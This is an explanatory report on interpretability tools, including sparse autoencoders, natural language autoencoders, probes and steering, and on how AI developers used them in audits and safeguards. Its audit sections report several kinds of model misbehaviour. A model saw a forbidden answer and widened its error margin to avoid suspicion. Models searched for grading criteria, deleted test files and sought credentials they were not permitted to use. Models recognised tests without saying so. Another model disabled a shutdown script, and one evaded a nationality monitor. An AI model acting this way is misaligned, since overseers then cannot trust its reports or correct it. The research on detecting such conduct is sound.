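Suppressing ten random features at the same strength caused no harmful actions in the first set of scenarios. This is good evidence that the particular features caused the effect, not a general disturbance to the model. Still, the researchers chose the strengths by trial and error. In one example, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, so the intervention may also have damaged its reasoning.

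Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature had one of the largest effects in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. In one, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to train a model on user data marked "do not use", but with the feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In most of the new misbehaviour, the model similarly went along with harmful instructions or tempting situations but did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

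When the researchers did not alter the activations, the features predicted only a small part of the variation in behaviour. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models came only partly from recognising tests. Even under the strongest suppression, the final model measured no worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

The white-box audit of Sonnet 4.5 informed Anthropic's view of the model's safety but does not seem to have changed the decision to release it. Anthropic chose the level of safeguards by comparing the model's dangerous capabilities with those of earlier models. The company did recommend that white-box audits become a standard part of pre-release testing.

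### Turning activations into sentences

In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used SAE features, attribution graphs and a new tool it then called an activation oracle. It later renamed the tool to distinguish it from an existing method of that name. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the tool works and what Anthropic found with it.

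A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, works like an SAE but compresses the activation into a passage of text instead of a list of features. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. It writes a description of the activation, less than 500 tokens long.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. It keeps the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from.

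If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, training tries to reduce the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖². The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the two averages are 0.15 and 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

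The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by adjusting its weights to reduce the error. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because the error does not change smoothly when one word replaces another. The verbalizer instead learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover more of the activation.

Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, so the team first trained both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting far from its original style.

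The training does not reward the descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two parts could end up using a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLAs helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model seemed to have inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples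 when they searched the training data.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the sum. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

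The team can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but told it in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activation at a single token, and odd answers became much more common.

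This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

### What the sentences get wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA wrongly described the text as referring to a specific chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that statements repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

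An auditor can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but can't do this for a claim about what the model believes. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it can infer things that the activation does not contain. Probes and SAEs only do simple arithmetic on the activation, so they are less able to add things that aren't in it. But an SAE can describe an activation only in terms of features it has learned.

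The researchers tested the NLA indirectly, by changing how obvious it should be to Opus 4.6 that it was in a test. They applied the NLA to 50 random tokens in each answer and counted the answer as aware if any description indicated awareness of a test. More than 5% of answers were counted as aware in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of these the model never mentioned a test. In real coding sessions the rate was 4%. When the team rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same. It also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of a test.

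These results support using NLAs to compare sets of tests, but not to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested. In a scenario that gave the model a reason to commit blackmail, awareness of being tested appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own answers. The 50 sampled tokens covered only a small part of each long answer, and even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of awareness could fail to mention it.

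Compute also limits the method. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the team found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. This rules out continuous monitoring of training, although SAEs or linear probes might use little enough compute for that.

### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used SAEs to check samples of the training data for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), researchers periodically collected transcripts from post-training and measured selected features, which represented concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and exploiting flaws in the scoring of a task. The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value in it was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and helped to discard uninteresting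 ones, such as those where Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

The monitoring detected behaviour that Anthropic did not want to reward. In one episode, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active while Mythos Preview searched its files for the grading criteria. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing this. The solution was valid, but rewarding it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral.

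Anthropic reports that it sometimes mitigated problems that the monitoring found. This is the clearest case of a white-box tool changing how the company trained a model, but Anthropic never used the features themselves as a training signal. A likely reason is that a model trained to suppress a "deception" feature might learn to deceive in ways the feature does not detect.

Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour check before giving its staff wide access to Mythos Preview in coding agents and similar tools. About a dozen sets of tests ran during this period, including one on a version of the model whose awareness of being tested had been suppressed. The combined results showed no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and research leaders allowed internal use to begin. White-box work was therefore one part of the evidence supporting this decision.

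The check missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared later in long sessions of internal use. In one case, Anthropic told the model not to read database records containing the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without disclosing that it had seen it. It also widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion became active only later. The model had already written down its reason for widening the margin, so the SAE helped more in judging how the episode began than in exposing the cover-up.

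Feature labels can also mislead. An earlier version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it did not have permission to use, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active as it did so. Moderately strengthening this feature made the model more likely to refuse. Weakening it also reduced the behaviour, because the model then stuck to ordinary methods. The feature seems to represent both the risky idea and a warning against it, so an auditor cannot tell from its activity alone what the model will do.

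Anthropic also used an NLA to look for unspoken awareness of testing. The company removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring, then examined the activation just before each of the model's responses. Of these responses, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unspoken. About 29% of the conversations contained some unspoken awareness. The same method found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 responses from real internal coding sessions.

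A linear probe for test awareness gave noisy results that agreed only weakly with the NLA's. The NLA and the SAE also gave different results when the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. The NLA's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, although the model wrote nothing about it. The SAE features indicated rule-breaking but not grading. Anthropic was inclined to trust the NLA because its descriptions mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. But Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about the grader had influenced the model's actions.

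Suppressing awareness of testing made an early version of Mythos Preview moderately more likely to misbehave, mainly by cooperating with misuse. Even then, it misbehaved less often than unaltered versions of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given its other evidence, Anthropic decided that unspoken awareness was too rare to undermine its overall assessment. Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners largely because of the model's hacking abilities, not because of anything found in its activations.

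White-box monitoring had become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards by the time it released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after publishing its assessment of Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic reported similar findings for Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and the interpretability analysis indicated that it recognised them as transgressive. It also showed significant awareness of tests and grading, as Claude Opus 4.8 had, but did not always mention it. In the assessment that included these findings, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's.

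### A harder version of the auditing game

Case studies from real audits do not show how much the tools help, because nobody knows everything the auditors missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore returned to the model from the auditing game, whose secret they knew, and had an AI agent investigate it. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and had different combinations of an SAE, an NLA and a search tool for the training data. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting reward models' mistakes.

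In an earlier automated version by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the planted documents but failed with one trained without them. This strengthened the suspicion that SAEs were mainly a complicated way to search training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their SAE and their NLA on general text that did not include the documents.

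Agents using the NLA could find the secret without access to the training data. The team had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. A typical successful agent noticed a strange behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and applied the NLA to the model's answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for particular habits, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

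NLAs also helped when agents could search all the training data, but not when they could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the planted documents. Those agents found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA was close to a distraction. NLAs did not help agents find significantly more of the individual bad habits either.

The test gave NLAs an advantage they would not have in a real audit, because the researchers applied both the NLA and the SAE to a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer often mentioned the bad habits but not reward models. Choosing the right layer would be harder in a real audit, where nobody knows the secret. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give agents credit for evidence from activations, because they thought the earlier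 rules undervalued it. The change was reasonable but probably also helped agents with white-box tools.

### What Anthropic built, and what others can use

Anthropic had to train the SAEs and NLAs for these audits itself, but it could reuse them across versions of the same model. The Sonnet 4.5 SAE worked on versions from different points in post-training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well too, though they did not study this carefully.

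Much of the thinking behind NLAs came from outside Anthropic or from people who had recently joined it. Other researchers had already trained language models to answer questions about activations. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design as Anthropic at about the same time. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version during its fellowship programme, which also produced circuit-tracer.

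Subhash Kantamneni, another lead author, had helped run the 113-dataset study in which SAEs compared badly with simple probes. Dan Mossing, who co-authored OpenAI's work on SAE attribution, is listed as an Anthropic author on the NLA paper. Both therefore had experience of SAEs' strengths and limits before they worked on an alternative.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code and trained NLAs for several popular open models, and Neuronpedia provides a website for trying them. As with SAEs, studying a different model requires training a new NLA. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 powerful GPUs, in addition to the earlier training on summaries.

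An activation oracle, which answers questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in, needs less computing than an NLA and may suit people who already know what they want to ask. The team tried starting an oracle's training from a finished NLA, but first training the oracle to reproduce the preceding text was simpler and often worked about as well with less computing. The oracles' answers varied with the wording of the question, and they sometimes gave confident answers that were made up. The team prefers NLAs for the early stages of an audit because they don't need a question, which could suggest an answer.

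## Components, results or need: comparing the cases

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Rakuten have reported running interpretability tools in live products, but none reports installing a ready-made SAE or probe. The table compares what each developer took from others, what it made itself and why.

| Case | What moved | What the developer built | Uptake | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind: libraries | Code for small open models, naming conventions, people | Garcon at Anthropic, Mishax at Google DeepMind | Research | Models too big for one machine; JAX and code that other teams maintain |
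| Google DeepMind: Gemma Scope | SAEs and transcoders, from Google to outsiders | A second suite, for Gemma 3 | Research | Training costs were holding back outside research |
| Rakuten: personal data filter | Open Llama weights, SAE and probe designs | The SAE and the classifiers, with Goodfire | Production | Must be cheap enough to run on every message |
| Alibaba: Qwen-Scope | SAE methods | SAEs for seven Qwen models | Research | To improve models as well as explain them |
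| Google: Gemini probes | Probe and cascade designs, people | A new way to combine tokens, data, serving | Production | Far cheaper than a second language model |
| Anthropic: misuse classifiers | Linear probe, a weighting idea, people | Training loss, data, second-stage classifier | Production for cyber misuse; at least a shadow test for weapons | Earlier classifiers used too much computing power |
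| OpenAI: SAE debugging | SAE and attribution methods | An SAE for GPT-4o | Research | To find out why a model misbehaves |
| OpenAI: activation classifiers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Production | More robust protection against misuse |
| Anthropic: pre-release audits | SAE and steering methods, people | SAEs and natural language autoencoders for its own models | Audit | Models may recognise a test without mentioning it |

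### Three explanations

One explanation for this pattern is that developers take up a tool because somebody has released its components. If so, uptake should be deepest where free components fit the developer's own model, and should lag for tools whose components have not been released.

Another explanation is results: developers adopt whatever has beaten the alternatives at a task they care about. If so, a tool should gain users after a favourable comparison with strong baselines and lose them after an unfavourable one, however much free software exists for it.

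The last explanation is need. Developers start from a costly problem, such as having to monitor all their traffic, and look for anything that reduces it. If so, companies with the same problem should adopt similar tools at about the same time, and a tool that solves no current problem should stay in research papers, even if it is free and works well.

### The case for supply

People who release tools usually argue that a lack of tools is holding others back. Nanda wrote TransformerLens because he was frustrated with the existing tools, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope because few outsiders could afford to train anything like it.

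Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* is more ambitious. Goodfire wants developers to be able to debug neural networks as programmers debug ordinary software, by tracing a fault to its cause, inspecting the program while it runs and editing the part responsible. The paper's main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering towards its users. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off". Goodfire argues that good debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace that vague impression to a specific change in the model.

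Goodfire also compares interpretability to the microscope, whose greatest contribution was a deeper understanding of biology, which had uses far beyond optics. If the comparison holds, it makes sense to build instruments before anyone has asked for them. Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time, so a tool that saved each of them a few months could speed up the whole field.

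Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and the ChatGPT episode shows that OpenAI had a problem but doesn't show that an SAE would have caught it. The microscope argument is also hard to test against a few years of evidence because, if it is right, the benefits could still come much later and in unexpected places.

### The case for results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to the opposite view after working on SAEs for much of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now want each project to have a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, and a "proxy task" on today's models to measure progress towards it. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and developing new ones only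 if those fail.

The team had spent 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately for a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could tell what a smaller error made possible or how small it had to be. The team learned far more from practical tasks, such as its test on harmful prompts. If researchers already know what they are looking for, the team now advises them to build a dataset for it instead of using an SAE.

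In another example, the team needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read Gemini's reasoning and found that it was confused, rather than protecting itself as it had seemed to be, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

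Nanda and colleagues warn from their work with real models that "if your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." Added complexity brings more settings, code and places for bugs, which matters most in production. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to this argument, saying that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They think it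 already attracts too many researchers because many of them enjoy it. If the critics are right, low uptake today is weak evidence of a tool's eventual value, though it still shows what developers find useful now.

Developers can also use findings without adopting a component. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points to a 2013 study in which Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a better classifier. The later discovery of "induction heads", parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to better designs for an alternative kind of language model. A developer can apply such a finding to its next model without downloading anything or mentioning interpretability, so the cases in the table may understate the field's influence.

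They may also overstate it, depending on what counts as interpretability. Like Sam Marks, Nanda and colleagues use the word only for work that tries to understand or explain a model's behaviour. That excludes misuse probes and even the steering in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Even this broader definition might not include a probe whose operator knows only that it works.

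### The case for need

Need has fewer advocates in the interpretability literature, but research on organisations recognises it as a factor in adoption. One influential model of how health services adopt new practices includes "tension for change", the degree to which people find their current situation inadequate or intolerable.

*Explaining high and low performers in complex intervention trials* (McMullen, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) applied that model to a trial in which supply was much the same for everyone. Twenty general practices in one London borough received free rapid HIV test kits to offer to new patients, the same basic training and £10 for each test, yet some did far more testing than others. The practices that did well tended to have strong leadership, spare staff time and staff who believed that patients would benefit. Finding an HIV-positive patient early in the trial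 seemed to strengthen their commitment.

The researchers worked backwards from the outcome, using interviews, documents and observation, so they could not measure how much each factor mattered. But free kits clearly did not guarantee use, and neither did objective need, since HIV was common throughout the borough. The difference was whether the staff saw the test as an answer to a problem of their own and had the time to make it work.

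The companies that monitor activations had such problems. At Google and Anthropic, the problem was the amount of computing that monitoring required, and at OpenAI it was the strength of existing safeguards.

### How a component can matter without being installed

The sociologist Everett Rogers, who popularised the study of how innovations spread, identified five attributes that affect whether people adopt one. Overbye-Thompson, Hamilton and Siew (2025), in *A diffusion of innovations measurement scale for reinvention, relative advantage, compatibility*, define them roughly as follows:

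- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces or competes with.
- Compatibility is how well it fits the adopter's needs, values and experience.
- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand or use.
- Trialability is how far people can test it before committing themselves.
- Observability is how easily others can see it and its benefits.

A linear probe does well on the first four. It costs much less than a second language model, works alongside a company's existing text classifiers, needs little code, and takes little computing power to try once the labelled data exists. An SAE does worse on complexity, and before 2024 it did very badly on trialability because a researcher had to train one before finding out whether it was useful.

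Gemma Scope let people try SAEs for free, and its users found that SAEs rarely had an advantage over other methods for detection. This trial also led to the attention probe, which Google later adapted for Gemini. A free component can therefore affect a product by making methods easier to compare, even if the comparison leads people to reject the component. It can also give people something to learn on, as the open libraries did for several researchers whom developers later hired.

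All these tools are weak on observability, because customers cannot see a probe and companies seldom describe theirs. The papers that Google and Anthropic published in January 2026 improved observability more than any code release, because other developers, perhaps including OpenAI, learned from them that the method worked on models of commercial size and roughly what it cost.

Overbye-Thompson and colleagues add a sixth attribute, reinvention, which is how much users can change an innovation as they adopt it. Earlier research links reinvention to heavier and longer-lasting use. It helps explain why recipes for probes spread further than trained weights. Google could adapt a published moving-window probe to its own task, whereas a downloaded SAE works only with one model and others closely related to it.

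The cases fit these concepts well but do not test them. Overbye-Thompson and colleagues developed their questions by asking students about uses such as unlocking a phone with their face. An AI developer's decision involves researchers, security staff and engineers, who may each see the same tool differently.

### Where each explanation falls short

Supply best explains research use. Outsiders could trace circuits in Gemma 2 or run probes on 113 datasets because Google had already paid for the SAEs. Supply explains production use poorly, since Goodfire trained a new SAE for Rakuten even though free ones existed for Llama 3.1 8B. No outsider could have released components that fit Gemini, Claude or GPT-5.6. Supply can explain the probes on those models only if it includes published methods, which would make it hard to distinguish from the ordinary spread of scientific ideas.

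Results explain why developers chose probes over SAEs to detect misuse, but not why they still use SAEs elsewhere. Anthropic kept SAEs in its audits although a plain text search had done as well in part of its own auditing game. Alibaba used SAE features to flag toxic text without publishing a comparison with a linear probe. Both companies may value SAEs because they can suggest things nobody had thought to look for. Nanda and colleagues share this reasonable motive, but few studies have measured the advantage against good baselines.

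Need could explain the timing, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported safeguards based on activations between January and July 2026, and all three used them against cyberattacks. But need does not explain why they chose probes or similar classifiers. Anthropic had already greatly reduced the compute its weapons classifiers used by running two language models in a cascade, and it turned to a probe because tests showed that a probe could save far more. The need also did not make these safeguards indispensable, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna without them.

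A combination of need, components and results seems the most plausible explanation for the misuse classifiers at Google and Anthropic. A costly problem led the companies to look for something better, published methods influenced which options they considered testing, and test results determined what they chose. Two tools that have not been used in products can help check this explanation.

### Deception probes

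A probe that could detect when a model was trying to deceive people would be extremely valuable, and early results looked excellent. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another consisted of answers in simple role-playing scenarios. The team then tested the probes in more realistic situations, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test.

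The probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the tests. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The Apollo team still judged its probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could recognise deceptive arguments for wrong answers to factual questions, and the results were less consistent. Accuracy was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on versions trained to reason. The researchers also removed the directions their probes relied on, one after another, and kept finding new ones that revealed deception, nearly 100 in some models. A developer therefore may not be able to rely on a single "deception" signal.

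The production systems that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have described detect users who want help with cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. None of them uses a probe to detect deception by the model. Anthropic came closest when it used SAE features, including some for deception, to check samples of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. A company could be running a deception probe without saying so, but it would have trouble knowing whether to trust the probe.

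Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They argue that the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, which are needed to test a detector. Chughtai had helped to write the Apollo paper, so the criticism applies partly to his own work.

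It can be hard to tell strategy from habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. To tell which, an observer would have to see what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. The same doubt arises with a language model that researchers rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor, but it may have learned this as a habit, without planning to hide anything.

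Role-playing causes another problem. Chat models are usually honest by default, so researchers, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, often place them in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. The model may then be playing a part without intending to mislead anyone, and a probe that scores very well may have learned to recognise role-playing rather than deception. A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe, so a false statement may be sincere.

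Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around these problems, such as detecting false statements instead of intentions, or training models to deceive. They expect these to help but not to be enough. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are sound for the models they studied, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that written reasoning may become less informative.

A deception probe is no harder to build than a misuse probe, so the difficulty of building one cannot explain why developers have not adopted it. There is at least some need, since OpenAI has called for ways of auditing models that go beyond their written reasoning, but developers lack results they can trust. Google could measure its misuse probe's errors because a security expert can judge whether a request is for malware. Nobody can yet label a model's intentions with the same confidence, and good scores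 on doubtful labels have not been enough to bring deception probes into use.

### Feature steering

Developers have taken steering one level further, to use in audits. Steering takes almost no effort to supply, because a researcher can make a steering direction from two sentences. When Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, they used steering to suppress the model's representations of being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often.

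Nanda and colleagues treat this as a model of good practice. They emphasise that the best method was a direction from a single pair of prompts, which SAEs did not beat despite years of work on them. Anthropic's results were less one-sided than this suggests, since an SAE feature had one of the largest effects in its longer automated conversations. Still, the direction from one pair of prompts did about as well as SAEs, which are much more expensive.

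The audit suited steering because more realistic tests, the obvious alternative, were hard to produce. A model can recognise text written by another language model, which rules out the easiest way of making tests. The auditors were also able to experiment. According to Nanda and colleagues, several directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without bringing out the misbehaviour, so the researchers had to keep trying to find out what was going on. They also warn that such a direction might contain some "misalignment" of its own and cause the behaviour it seems to reveal, although they doubt this happened here.

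Developers cannot experiment like this on the users of a live service, and they have other ways to change how a model behaves, such as better instructions or more training. OpenAI and Goodfire both found that strong steering can also make answers incoherent. Goodfire has withdrawn the interface that let customers steer Llama. None of the developers discussed here reports steering a commercial model as a routine part of a product.

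Steering may be more useful during training, as in the Qwen team's work on repetition. In a project that Nanda and colleagues supervised, Casademunt and Juang removed the directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activations while fine-tuning it, for example to prevent emergent misalignment. They left the training data unchanged. A model trained this way would need no steering in use, and customers could not tell that its developer had used an interpretability tool.

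### What would have happened without the releases

Google and Anthropic would probably have used probes even if nobody had released an interpretability library or an SAE. Linear probes were described in the literature in 2016, and Anthropic had its own tool for reading activations before TransformerLens existed. Both companies built their own training data and serving systems, which were most of the work. Once Google had defined the task and the score, AlphaEvolve quickly found a design very similar to one the researchers had invented.

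AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which came from a study that relied on Gemma Scope. Without that study, Google might have started with a weaker design and taken longer, or another group might have published the same idea. Google could still have tested its own SAEs on harmful prompts without releasing them, but it would not have had the broader evidence from 113 datasets.

It is much harder to imagine these tools without published methods. The developers took the cascade, the moving window, the SAE and much of attribution from papers, many of them by outsiders. Anthropic and Chalnev independently developed nearly the same natural language autoencoder, which suggests that a capable team will often find the next step by itself. But both built on the same published research, so this does not show what either would have done without it.

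The developers' own teams also complicate the question. The model that McMullen and colleagues used includes "absorptive capacity", an organisation's ability to find new knowledge, interpret it and fit it into existing systems, which depends on what its staff already know. An in-house team makes a company less dependent on outside code and helps it make better use of published research. Some members of those teams had learned to do interpretability work using the open libraries, so we cannot assume that the same teams would have existed without the releases.

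Rakuten's position was different because it built its filter with Goodfire, a specialist company. Goodfire relied on an open model and on published designs for its SAE and attention probes. Without these releases, Rakuten could probably still have had a filter, since the fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier performed about as well, but probably not one that used an SAE. Open releases seem to have affected which tool Rakuten used more than whether it could solve its problem.

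The available evidence does not show how much time the releases saved. Free components, favourable results for probes and the cost of monitoring all increased over the same few years. Researchers at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also read one another's papers, and the companies sometimes employ the same people, so their decisions are not independent cases. It would help to know when each company first experimented internally with probes, and to have a detailed account from a developer with few ties to the open research community. OpenAI could supply some of this information by saying where its activation classifiers came from.
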